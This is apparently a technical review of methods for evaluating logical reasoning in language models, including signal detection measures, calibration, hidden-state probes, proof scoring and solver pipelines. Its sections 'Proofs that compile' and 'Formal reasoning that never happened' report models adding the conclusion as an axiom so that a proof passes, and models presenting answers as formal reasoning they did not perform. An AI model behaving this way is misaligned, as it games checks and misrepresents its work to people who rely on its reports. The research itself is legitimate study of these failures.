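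To derive the formulas from the assumptions, we set the midpoint at 0, so the evidence averages d′/2 for True items and −d′/2 for False ones. A threshold at c then gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′ = z(H) − z(FA), and adding them gives c = −[z(H) + z(FA)]/2. In the simple model of logit differences used for circuits, the signal *s* corresponds to d′/2 and the bias *b* to −c, both in units of the noise's standard deviation.

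The formulas fail for a constant responder because z(1) is infinite. A common remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of True and False items. On 50 True and 50 False items, the always-True model then has H = FA = 50.5/51, which gives a d′ of 0 and a c of −2.33. But when the labels are uneven, the correction produces a spurious d′. With 80 True and 20 False items, the same model has H = 80.5/81 and FA = 20.5/21, which gives a d′ of 0.52. Making the additions proportional to the number of items of each kind removes this error.

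The formulas also assume that the evidence varies equally for True and False items. If it doesn't, d′ depends on the threshold. Suppose the evidence averages 0 for False items, with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 1 for True items, with a standard deviation of 2. A threshold of 0.5 gives 60% hits, 31% false alarms and a d′ of 0.75. A threshold of −1 gives 84% hits, 84% false alarms and a d′ of 0, although the distributions are the same. A single pair of H and FA can't show whether the assumption holds, so d′ is only a rough estimate of a very biased model's ability to discriminate.

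A model can rationally favour the commoner answer, and the theory shows by how much. If π is the base rate, the threshold that maximizes accuracy is:

best c = −ln[π / (1 − π)] / d′

The threshold that maximizes accuracy is 0 on a balanced test, but −1.39 when 80% of the items are true and d′ is 1. A model with the latter threshold answers True to 94% of the items and is 81.4% accurate, barely better than the 80% it would get by always answering True.

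### Sensitivity on the "probably" and "must" benchmark

The accuracies that Hasan and colleagues published for their 29 models are enough to estimate both quantities. Treating Yes as True, H is Acc(Yes), the average accuracy on questions where Yes is correct, and FA is 1 − Acc(No). Hasan and colleagues do not report d′ or c, so the values below are calculated here from their accuracies.

| | H | FA | d′ | c | Competence floor |
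|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 0.130 | 1.58 | 0.34 | 0.675 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.948 | 0.782 | 0.84 | −1.20 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.455 | 0.202 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.455 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.938 | 0.905 | 0.22 | −1.42 | 0.095 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.518 | 0.466 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.495 | 0.531 | −0.09 | −0.03 | 0.469 |

DeepSeek-R1 32B is much better than Llama at telling the two kinds of question apart, but its competence floor is less than half of Llama's. Its floor is low mainly because it is so strongly biased towards answering Yes. Llama has almost no bias and almost no sensitivity, and its floor is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Gemma 3 12B is one of the nine models whose floor exceeds 0.5, yet its d′ is only 0.13, so an unbiased model can exceed 0.5 with very little sensitivity.

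The equal-variance model predicts that DeepSeek-R1 32B would get 66% of each kind of question right if its d′ stayed the same and its threshold were 0. That is higher than the published floor of every model except Gemma 4 31B, although removing the other models' biases would raise their floors too.

These figures are imprecise because the benchmark counts unclear answers as wrong, so the calculation treats them as Yes when No was correct. This affects Llama most. If its unclear answers were spread evenly over the questions, dropping them would raise its d′ to about 0.31, slightly above Qwen3 0.6B but still far below DeepSeek-R1 32B.

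Pooling the wordings also hides differences between them. DeepSeek-R1 32B has a d′ of 1.29 on the plain questions and 0.21 on the negated ones, some of which are ambiguous. Qwen3 0.6B has a d′ of 0.87 on the plain questions, where it answered Yes to 99.7% of the valid inferences and 97.0% of the invalid ones. When rates are this close to 100%, a few answers can change d′ considerably. If the model had answered Yes to 99.0% of the valid inferences instead of 99.7%, its d′ would have been only 0.45.

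Like the benchmark's own bias score, the pooled criterion measures how much a model favours answering "Yes", not how readily it accepts conclusions, so it can be 0 for a model that accepts every inference.

The same formulas help explain why, on the syllogisms of Poddar and colleagues, Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking had higher accuracy but Gemma 3 27B had a higher F1. The published precision and recall imply a d′ of about 2.6 and a c of 1.5 for Qwen, compared with a d′ of 1.4 and a c of −0.8 for Gemma. Qwen was better at telling valid syllogisms from invalid ones, but it accepted too few of the valid ones, which greatly lowered its F1.

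### Moving the criterion on its own

Separating the two quantities is most useful if one can change without the other. Two studies from late 2026 tested whether this happens in language models, but neither tested logic.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open-weight models whether German texts were written by a person or by an AI. Some prompts stated that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. A model that uses this information should answer "AI" more readily when the stated share is higher, but the share doesn't help it tell the texts apart.

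Between the 20% and 80% prompts, c moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always towards "AI". In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts, so c had little room to move. The average change was 1.19 for c and 0.14 for d′. The change in d′ was statistically reliable in 28 of the 72 comparisons, but in no consistent direction. The clearest test comes from the 14 comparisons in which the answers were not nearly constant, where c shifted reliably in all 14 and d′ in three.

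Laubrock also compared the size of the shift with what probability theory prescribes. Raising the base rate from 20% to 80% should raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln 16, or 2.77, for every text. The six base models shifted too little, by 0.18 to 1.40 on average. After post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, five of the six shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93. The shift also depended on wording, falling from 10.65 to 5.61 for the post-trained Gemma 3 4B when the sentence gave the human share first.

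Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied when a model should act. On an existing test of whether to call a software tool, two models had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 but made opposite errors. Gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool, even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most items, including many where it shouldn't have.

Dong and colleagues wrote their own test questions, such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room, or in a dangerously wet one. A rule scores how much closer each action brings the room to normal. They then fitted a curve to each model's rate of Yes answers at each score. The curve's slope measures sensitivity, and the score at which the curve crosses 50% measures the criterion. Of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, 18 answered Yes too rarely. Of two Mistral-Small-24B releases of the same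 size, one answered Yes too often and the other too rarely.

The researchers next changed the criterion directly by pushing a model's internal activity in the direction associated with its Yes answers, then training an ordinary copy of the model to imitate the result. This moved the criterion towards Yes in all four models they tried it on, with no statistically significant change in sensitivity. Accuracy on new questions rose by one to five points. Training on the correct answers both shifted the criterion and raised sensitivity, and accuracy rose by 17 to 24 points. Reluctance to say Yes therefore seems to explain only part of the models' errors.

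A criterion measured with only one wording can have several causes. Dong and colleagues also asked 16 models whether using the tool was a mistake, so that answering "No" meant acting. Four of the models turned out mainly to prefer the word "No", while the other twelve were reluctant to act under either wording.

### Ranking scores that need no threshold

Researchers who can see a model's probabilities can use them to check whether it distinguishes True items from False ones, even when it always answers True. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each item is true, giving 0.97, 0.93 and 0.91 to three True items and 0.92, 0.88 and 0.85 to three False ones. It answers True to all six, so its accuracy is 50% and its corrected d′ is 0. But the True item has the higher probability in eight of the nine possible pairings of a True item with a False one.

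That share, 8/9 or 0.89, is the model's *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen True item scores higher than a randomly chosen False one. The curve plots hits against false alarms as the threshold moves. An AUC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means a perfect ranking. Under the equal-variance assumption, sensitivity is d′ = √2 × z(AUC). Laubrock had to calculate d′ this way because the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts in 23 of 36 conditions.

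Bias alone cannot explain an AUC below 0.5, because it raises or lowers every score equally and leaves their order unchanged. The post-trained Qwen3-8B judged newspaper passages with a d′ of −1.01, so it tended to rate the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. A simple classifier based on word frequencies separated the same passages almost perfectly, so they contained useful clues, but the model treated many of these as evidence for the wrong source.

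AUC also has limits. A user who receives six answers of "True" gains nothing from the good ranking behind them. AUC can also understate a model's ability when a test mixes several types of question. Suppose a model ranks True items above False ones within both the plain and the negated questions, but gives every negated question a lower probability of "True" than any plain one. The True negated items will then rank below the False plain items, and the pooled AUC will be less than 1.

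### Calibration

In the six-item example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.90 would make five of the six answers correct. *Calibration* methods try to find such a threshold by estimating the model's bias toward an answer and removing it. Contextual calibration, from 2021, is one of the earliest such methods for language models. Researchers replace the question with content-free text, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each answer. They then divide each answer's probability on real items by its probability on the content-free text.

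Suppose the model gives True a probability of 0.90 for "N/A" and 0.85 for a real item:

True: 0.85 / 0.90 = 0.94

False: 0.15 / 0.10 = 1.50

After the values for True and False are rescaled to add up to 1, the probability of True is 0.39, so the verdict is False. The model favours True for this item, but less strongly than when there is nothing to judge.

Later methods estimate the preference differently. Hasan and colleagues describe a 2023 method that used words from the subject of the test instead of "N/A", and a 2024 method that used the model's average prediction over a batch of test items. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) points out that for two labels, all these methods just move one threshold on the log-odds. In the example, the threshold moves from 0 to ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and the item's log-odds of 1.73 fall below it.

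Moving a threshold changes the answers but not how the items rank, so it cannot improve the AUC. If a model's scores contain no information about the question, calibration can at best replace a constant answer with a guess. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* found nine such conditions, and in eight of them no method restored even a rough balance between the two labels.

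Contextual calibration assumes that a model should give every label the same probability when the input has no content, as *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) notes. This assumption fails on logic tests. If the premises are "N/A", an ordinary conclusion does not follow from them, so "False" or "Unknown" is the right answer. A model that correctly gave False a high probability would look biased, and the correction would push its other answers towards True. Averaging over a batch avoids this problem but assumes that the batch is balanced. If every item were True, batch averaging would still turn many of the answers into False.

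In 2026, Bhatt and Ivanova compared three corrections. Theirs estimates the preference from a small set of questions with equal numbers of each label. The table shows the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B when that set had 100 questions.

| | Uncorrected | Input without content | Batch average | Labelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, 2 options | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
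| Entailment (SNLI), 3 options | 49.0% | 60.7% | 53.3% | 54.4% |
| Social science, 4 options | 69.7% | 55.7% | 69.7% | 69.4% |

On reading comprehension, most of the errors came from the model's preference for one answer. With that preference removed, the base model did about as well as the uncorrected instruction-tuned version. On entailment, the task closest to a logic test, no method scored above 61%, so either the model could not tell many of the items apart or the corrections were poor. On the social-science questions, the model did much worse when corrected using an input without content.

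Corrections based on labelled questions worked best overall on the two-option tasks, but a researcher must already know some of the answers. The labelled questions must also come from the test being corrected, because these corrections seldom carry over to another model, dataset or prompt format.

### Information in the hidden states

Calibration works with the scores a model gives its possible answers, but the network may also hold information that never reaches those scores. Researchers look for it with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity, or *hidden state*, to predict a property such as whether a conclusion follows. They score the probe against the gold labels, not the network's own output, so its accuracy does not measure circuit faithfulness.

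In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave eight models 80 yes/no questions about cause and effect with premises that contradict common sense, such as that smoking prevents lung cancer. The models answered correctly 35% to 52.5% of the time, while a probe on the same hidden states was right at least 96.9% of the time. Larger models did not answer clearly better, even though the Qwen models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

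Ding and Zhang trained the probe only on questions where common sense and the premises support the same answer. A probe that relied on common sense would have failed on questions where the two conflict, but this one did not. A control probe trained on shuffled labels was at least 30 points less accurate.

Whether the models use this information is less clear. In Qwen2.5-7B, Ding and Zhang deleted the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction, using 30 pairs of questions that differed in which event was the cause. This shrank the difference between the model's outputs for the two questions in a pair by 96%, while deleting a random direction had almost no effect. But pushing the state along the probe's direction did not reliably change the answers.

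Replacing the model's whole late-layer state with one from a matching commonsense question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. This shows that the late state largely determines the answer, but it doesn't show that the original state contained the right one, because the replacement state may have carried the answer to the question it came from.

*When Decodability Is Not Enough* (Smitha Muthya Sudheendra and Jaideep Srivastava, 2026) examines the gap between probes and behaviour for logical validity. Klein's *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) cites their work to support the point that a probe's accuracy need not reflect what a model uses.

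*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found that the direction for validity was strongly aligned with the direction for plausibility in the models it studied. Pushing a model along the plausibility direction changed its judgements of validity, and vice versa. The Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models were 81% to 91% accurate when they answered directly, and all ten models exceeded 89% when they wrote out their reasoning first. Part of a model's apparent inability in direct answers can therefore disappear when it reasons before answering.

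### Does unused information count as competence?

Ding and Zhang argue that a wrong answer need not mean that a model is unable to answer correctly. The best support for this view comes from cases where a modest change brings a model's answers into line with the probe's results. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this distinction in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers. If the models had lacked the ability altogether, probes should have been much worse at separating the statements before post-training.

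*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) supports the same view. It used hidden states from a model's written reasoning to build directions that help the model answer without writing any reasoning. On a task about judging causes, these directions raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B to 86%, higher than its accuracy with written reasoning.

Sceptics can reply that a successful probe may be computing the answer itself. The premises of a logic problem determine the gold label, so a hidden state that only preserves the text contains enough information for a sufficiently powerful classifier to work out the label. In Laubrock's results on authorship, for example, probes identified AI texts well, but so did classifiers that counted words and used no internal states from a language model. Probes trained on newspaper passages also ranked short chat messages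 in the wrong order, so they had not found a general sign of AI authorship.

A probe can also measure a mixture of properties without losing any accuracy. Klein gives a short proof. Let T be 1 if an item has the property of interest and 0 if it does not, and let N be 1 or 0 for some other property. Compare two scores:

score 1 = T

score 2 = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Score 2 is at least 1 for every item with the property and at most α, which is less than 1, for every item without it. Both scores therefore have a perfect AUC, although score 2 also depends on N. If T is validity and N is plausibility, a "validity" probe with a perfect AUC could be partly measuring plausibility.

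Klein found this kind of mixture in probes he trained to predict how a restaurant review rated the service, using reviews in which the ratings of service and food usually agreed. Among the Qwen2.5-7B probes whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the best one's, changing only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service. Training on reviews in which the two ratings were unrelated removed most of the systematic effect. A validity probe likewise needs training items in which valid conclusions are no more believable than invalid ones, or a test like Ding and Zhang's in which validity and believability conflict.

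*Representation Without Control* (2026) found a property that a probe could read from a model's activity, but steering along the probe's direction did not control the output. The paper treats a model's behaviour, readable information and causal control as three separate standards of evidence. Steering can also work where a probe performs poorly. On the causal-judgement task where steering raised Qwen's accuracy to 86%, the probe of its reasoning states was the weakest of all, with an AUC of 0.52.

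Another useful control is to train a second classifier on the model's answer scores and compare it with the one trained on hidden states. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) did this for Pythia-1.4B on a task that required tracking facts in the prompt. On items that the fully visible scores got wrong, the hidden-state classifier had no detectable advantage over the score-based classifier at the later of two training checkpoints. Some apparently hidden information may therefore have reached the output, where a better decision rule could use it. The test covered only one small model, so it doesn't show how common this is.

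The two views are partly about different questions. Information that a model represents but that never affects its answers doesn't help someone who relies on the model to check arguments. A developer deciding whether to retrain the model has good reason to care about that information, because it suggests that the fault may lie in how the model turns what it represents into an answer. Such a fault may not be easy to fix. Post-training improved answers about negated statements but made judgements of authorship worse on average.

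The strongest evidence that a model uses logical information is that changing the information changes its answer. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave four models problems such as "A is True, B is False, C = (not A or not B). C is". The right answer is True, and changing B to True makes it False. When the researchers copied the hidden state for B's original value into the changed problem, the output moved back towards True.

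These tests used only pairs that a model answered correctly in both versions, which excludes any model that always gives the same answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, 38.4% of the pairs qualified when the facts came first, although the model got 63.9% of the original problems right. The experiment therefore shows that the models use the truth values when they answer correctly, but not whether they still hold the right information when they answer incorrectly.

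## Checking the derivation instead of the label

Probes can suggest that a network holds logical information, but they don't show that it can get from the premises to the answer. A stricter test is to check the derivation, the steps in between. Either the model writes these steps itself, or it translates the problem into formal logic and a solver derives them. The solver method depends on translation faithfulness, because the solver works only from the formulas. When a model writes its own proof, the proof's validity doesn't establish written-reasoning faithfulness, because the model may have reached its answer another way.

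### Why a proof is hard to guess

In one of Tafjord and colleagues' examples, the question is whether Charlie is quiet. Charlie is big and blue. Blue people are kind, kind people are young, and anyone who is big and young is quiet. Three other statements are irrelevant. A coin toss gives the right label half the time, but a correct proof must use the right five statements out of eight, and someone picking five at random has a 1 in 56 chance of choosing them. The proof must also apply them in a workable order. Charlie is blue, so he is kind, and therefore young. Since he is also big, he is quiet.

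When the proof is checked, a model that always answers "True" can earn credit only on items where that answer is correct, and only if it can construct their proofs. Consistent premises never prove both a statement and its negation, so a wrong "True" has no valid proof. For example, if the premises prove that Fae the cat is not herbivorous, the model can still answer "True" to "Fae is herbivorous", but no series of valid steps leads to that answer.

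This protection doesn't cover answers that depend on the absence of a proof, such as Unknown in an open-world test and many False answers in a closed-world test.

### Answers and proofs scored side by side

Tafjord and colleagues trained a model, also called ProofWriter, to give both an answer and a proof. They gave a proof credit only if it exactly matched one of the gold proofs. The table shows results on questions that need five steps of reasoning. PRover is an earlier system, also from 2020.

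| | Answers right | Proofs right |
|---|---|---|
| PRover, trained on up to five steps | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| ProofWriter, trained on up to five steps | 99.3% | 86.4% |
| ProofWriter, trained on up to three steps, whole proof at once | 72.9% | 27.4% |
| ProofWriter, trained on up to three steps, one step at a time | 98.9% | 87.8% |

The first two rows come from the original RuleTaker questions and the last two from a corrected closed-world version. PRover and ProofWriter have identical answer scores in the first two rows, but their proof scores differ by 21 points. The largest gap between answers and proofs is in the third row, where the model had to write longer proofs than any in its training data.

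The overall proof scores can overstate how well a model constructs proofs, because about 8,000 of the 20,000 test questions have no proof. For those questions, the correct output is "None" with a default label, which is False for a plain statement and True for a negated one. A program that never proved anything would score about 40% for both answers and proofs. The model in the third row scored 88.9% on proofs overall, but it gave a correct proof for only about 81% of the questions that have one.

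Matching against gold proofs also requires a complete list of them, which is feasible only for small problems. Some five-step questions have more than 3,000 proofs. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses a proof checker instead, so any valid proof can pass. In its benchmark, ProofGrid, models write proofs in a formal language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. The checker tolerates small slips in notation and finds the first substantive error.

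Models that scored similarly on a test of final answers scored very differently when they had to write proofs. On MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 91.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91%. On one of ProofGrid's proof-writing tasks, the same models scored 35%, 49% and 94%. The two tests differ in their problems as well as their scoring, so the comparison doesn't show how many of the MATH 500 answers lacked sound reasoning.

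### Scoring each step

A proof that fails can still be mostly right, and one that passes can be needlessly long. *FineLogic*, a framework from Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, scores three properties of each step:

- **Validity:** the step's conclusion follows from the statements it uses.
- **Relevance:** a later step uses that conclusion.
- **Atomicity:** the step applies exactly one rule of inference.

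In Fae's proof, the step from "Fae is a cat" to "Fae is a carnivore" is valid, atomic and relevant. Jumping from the premises straight to "Fae is not herbivorous" would be valid but not atomic. Adding "Fae is a carnivore or a dog" would be valid but irrelevant, because no later step depends on it.

Zhou and colleagues report the share of solutions in which every step has a given property. The table compares these shares with final-answer accuracy on three tests. FLD consists of computer-generated problems that need up to 19 steps.

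| | FLD accuracy | FOLIO accuracy | ProntoQA accuracy | All steps valid | All relevant | All atomic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 74.4% | 99.0% | 7.6% | 56.2% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3% | 81.8% | 99.4% | 13.1% | 33.8% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0% | 46.5% | 48.9% | 4.5% | 17.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on proofs in English | 67.5% | 57.1% | 99.6% | 40.9% | 8.5% | 13.0% |
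| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on proofs in symbols | 63.2% | 56.2% | 99.8% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

On FLD and FOLIO, the fine-tuned Llama models wrote fully valid solutions about three times as often as DeepSeek-R1, even though DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate. Fine-tuning on English proofs also made Llama's solutions more likely to contain an unused step. Such a step makes a proof longer but not wrong, and it isn't visible from accuracy alone.

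One invalid step fails the whole solution, so GPT-4o could score 7.6% even if most of its steps were valid. If errors were independent, a model whose steps were valid 77% of the time would get about the same score on ten-step solutions. Each model has one set of step scores rather than one for each test, so the scores can't show how often a right answer came with an invalid step.

The results also depend on the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which classified steps as valid and atomic or not. Its labels matched a manual check of 200 steps more than 98% of the time. If it wrongly rejected 2% of valid steps, it would fail about 18% of perfect ten-step solutions. That is too small to explain the gap between 7.6% and 40.9%, but it makes the exact figures uncertain.

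None of the three definitions requires the last step to reach the answer. A solution could prove only that Fae is a carnivore, then give the answer "True", and every step would still be valid. Step scores therefore need a separate check that the steps establish the answer.

### From text to logic to label

A solver removes the need to judge each step, because its own steps follow fixed rules. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models...*, compared this method with ordinary written reasoning. Their system works in three stages:

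1. **Text to logic.** The language model turns each sentence into a formula. "Every cat is a carnivore" becomes ∀x (Cat(x) → Carnivore(x)), which means that anything that is a cat is a carnivore.
2. **Logic to solver.** A fixed program converts the formulas into the solver's own notation. If a formula is malformed, the run fails.
3. **Solver to label.** The solver tries to derive the conclusion or its negation, and the result becomes True, False or Undetermined.

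For strong models, the solver made almost no difference on standard tests. It helped more on longer problems. At 14 to 17 steps, the solver method kept 76.7% of the accuracy it had at one or two steps, while written reasoning kept 62.2%.

The solver can still reach the correct label without the intended inference. Suppose the model mistranslates the premise "Fae is a cat" as "Fae is not herbivorous". The conclusion is now one of the premises, so the solver proves it immediately, without using the rules about cats and carnivores.

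*Contradictory premises* imply every statement. In one group of FOLIO problems, one premise states that James works in the lab and another that he does not. From the first, it follows that either James works in the lab or the moon is made of cheese. Since the second says he doesn't work there, the moon must be made of cheese. The same form of argument proves that the moon is not made of cheese, so a solver could return True or False depending on whether it tried to prove the conclusion or its negation first.

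A *default label* can fill the gap when the solver produces nothing. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke's system picks one of the three labels at random if a run fails. If E is the share of runs that succeed and A is the accuracy on those runs, then:

expected accuracy = E × A + (1 − E) / 3

A model with E = 40% and A = 95% would have an expected accuracy of 58%, and 20 of those points would come from random labels. This could have happened with the smallest versions of DeepSeek-R1, which had success rates close to zero because they kept trying to solve the problems in ordinary language. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke avoid this problem by reporting E and A separately.

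In a closed-world test, the solver can return a default answer even when the code runs without error. If the model leaves out a rule, the solver can't derive the conclusion and returns False, which is correct whenever the gold label is False. A fault of this general kind can make a capable model seem to give the same answer every time. DeepSeek R1's solver code, for example, never identified a true ProntoQA statement as true.

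### Proofs that compile

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models exploit the gap between a valid proof and a faithful translation. The researchers gave 203 problems from FOLIO and 100 from another test, Multi-LogiEval, to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. In the "unified" approach, a model wrote the premises as axioms, stated the conclusion as a theorem and proved it in one program. Lean, a proof-checking language, then checked the program.

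Between 87% and 99% of the programs compiled, meaning that Lean accepted them, but a program can compile without proving anything. The prompt's worked example of an Uncertain answer, for instance, contains only a list of axioms and a comment that no proof is possible. When models could choose their own answer, they chose Uncertain on 27% to 43% of the problems. Their True and False answers were right 94% to 98% of the time.

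Kim and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, judge the translations behind 124 wrong True or False answers from the unified approach. It found 95 (77%) faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer unless the gold label is wrong, the premises contradict each other, the question is ambiguous or the judge has missed a mistranslation. All four occurred. Eight FOLIO problems had contradictory premises or a wrong label, some Multi-LogiEval questions had two readings, and a manual check of 50 judged cases found six in which the judge had missed an error.

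In another experiment, the models had to try to prove each conclusion True in one run and False in another. If the premises are consistent and translated faithfully, at most one of these proofs should succeed. Depending on the model and the prompt, both succeeded for 7 to 11 FOLIO problems. Without the eight faulty problems, the number fell to zero to four, so most of these double proofs came from errors in the test.

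When the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough, the judge found 17 of 49 wrong answers unfaithful, compared with 12 of 75 without the hint. Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming in the unified approach, but acknowledge that their methods could have missed some.

The problem persisted when the model had to write the axioms first and then prove the theorem without changing them. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of its 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the added axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the axioms from the two stages exposes these additions. DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms, but its errors were in the original translation, so the comparison can't detect them.

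One FOLIO problem shows that a correct answer can come from an unfaithful translation. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. Proving this requires a rule that connects Tokyo with those Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, which made the proof trivial, and answered True, matching the gold label. The judge did not flag the mistranslation. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, failed to find a proof and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then identified the axiom as illegitimate, so it answered Uncertain, which was marked wrong because the gold label was True.

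### Formal reasoning that never happened

Models can also present an answer as the result of formal reasoning they did not carry out. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) calls this *scope laundering*. The written reasoning is unfaithful because the stated procedure did not produce the answer.

They gave five models clauses from real non-disclosure agreements and asked whether each clause entailed a statement, contradicted it or did neither (Neutral). The models answered in several ways. In one, they classified the text directly. In another, they translated it into logic and then had to state what a solver would return for their formulas. The researchers also ran the formulas through Z3, an actual solver.

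| | Direct answer | Model's own "formal" answer | Z3's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Every model's own answers were more accurate than Z3's answers from the same formulas, so the models can't simply have been reporting what the formulas implied. Wang and colleagues found scope laundering in all five models. They suggest that the models filled gaps with unstated assumptions, whereas Z3 returned Neutral when a necessary assumption was missing. Always giving the most common label would have scored 48%, which is higher than the solver method scored with DeepSeek or Llama.

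The model isn't always wrong when it disagrees with the solver. If a translation omits something the contract states, Z3 may wrongly return Neutral while the model, which has read the text, answers correctly. Still, a lawyer who is told that an answer came from formal reasoning may trust it more than an ordinary guess. The size of the effect is uncertain because some published figures are inconsistent. For example, DeepSeek's accuracy and error rates for its own formal answers add up to about 110%.

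The study also shows why proof checking is difficult outside formal problems. In one example, a clause limits the use of information to the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the statement to judge is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. A lawyer might accept this inference, but it also assumes that the agreement states the purpose of disclosure. When Wang and colleagues relabelled the data by strict logic, they changed 71 labels from Entailment to Neutral. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of the items, and most of their disagreements were about whether a statement followed or only seemed to. People therefore have to settle what counts as a premise in ordinary legal text before a program can check the proof.

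### Checking a translation without a language model

The remaining weak point is the translation itself. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) presents a program that checks translations by fixed rules. The program analyses the English sentence with a hand-written grammar and lists the possible readings. It then converts each supported reading into a formula and uses Z3 to test whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If one matches, the program certifies the translation. If none matches, it rejects the translation when it has searched every supported reading and abstains when the search is incomplete.

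Clark and Katz compared the program with "learned" baselines, which rely on language models. Some prompt a model to label a formula as faithful or unfaithful. Others translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the original sentence. The hardest test was LongFaithCheck, a new set of long sentences. Three small models produced 3,000 translations of these sentences, and 692 (23.1%) were right.

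| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Best learned baseline | 70.2% | 63.9% |
| Mistral-7B as judge | 26.2% | 51.3% |
| Reject everything | 76.9% | 50.0% |
| Accept every well-formed formula | 66.0% | 77.9% |

The table shows why Clark and Katz focus on balanced accuracy. Rejecting every translation is more accurate than the best learned baseline, although it identifies no correct ones. Mistral had the opposite problem. It accepted 97.8% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% of the wrong ones, so it answered "faithful" almost every time.

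In the last row, a simple check for well-formed formulas beat every learned method on balanced accuracy, because 1,288 of the translations were malformed. On another part of the benchmark, where every formula was well formed, the check scored 50% and the best model judge scored 74.4%. Model judges can therefore detect some errors of meaning, but the judges here were small. GPT-4.1-mini's much better results in *FineLogic* came from judging single steps, which is a different task.

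FOL-Proof's near-perfect scores depend on what counts as a correct translation. The benchmark has one gold formula for each sentence and accepts only translations that are logically equivalent to it, allowing for limited differences in the names of properties, such as "saw" for "see". This excludes other legitimate readings. For example, "Some student read every book" usually means that one student read them all, but it can also mean that every book was read by at least one student. FOL-Proof accepts either reading, but the benchmark counts the second as an error.

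Clark and Katz argue that such disagreements reflect real ambiguity and that accuracy would be 100% if these cases were counted as correct. Their argument is less convincing for 42 ProntoQA sentences of the form "Cats are not herbivorous". The program accepted translations that mean "Not all cats are herbivorous", a reading that Clark and Katz agree people would not normally intend. With that translation, a solver could no longer prove that Fae is not herbivorous, so a certified formula could still lead to the wrong label.

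The program also works only on a limited range of English, and Clark and Katz adapted its conversion rules to each benchmark. It abstained on 22% of ProofWriter's correct translations. When they required certificates for the question and every premise, the system answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter's questions, all correctly. When they accepted the first usable translation instead, it answered 89.8%, and 85.2% of those answers were right. The certified system would suit someone who needs reliable answers and can handle the unanswered questions another way.

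### Proofs written after the answer

Even a valid proof from faithful premises may be post-hoc reasoning. Tafjord and colleagues raised this concern about the version of ProofWriter that wrote whole proofs at once, and they asked the model separately whether each step of a proof followed. When a model trained on questions of at most three steps was given five-step questions, 27.4% of its proofs were right, but it confirmed every step in only about half of these. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found a similar inconsistency in much newer models, which often wrote faulty steps that they rejected when shown them alone.

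How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true can accept a valid proof however the model found it. Finding the proof takes some ability to infer or a memory of a similar proof, while a model can answer True every time without either. But a researcher who wants to know why the model gave its answer needs evidence that the answer depended on the proof.

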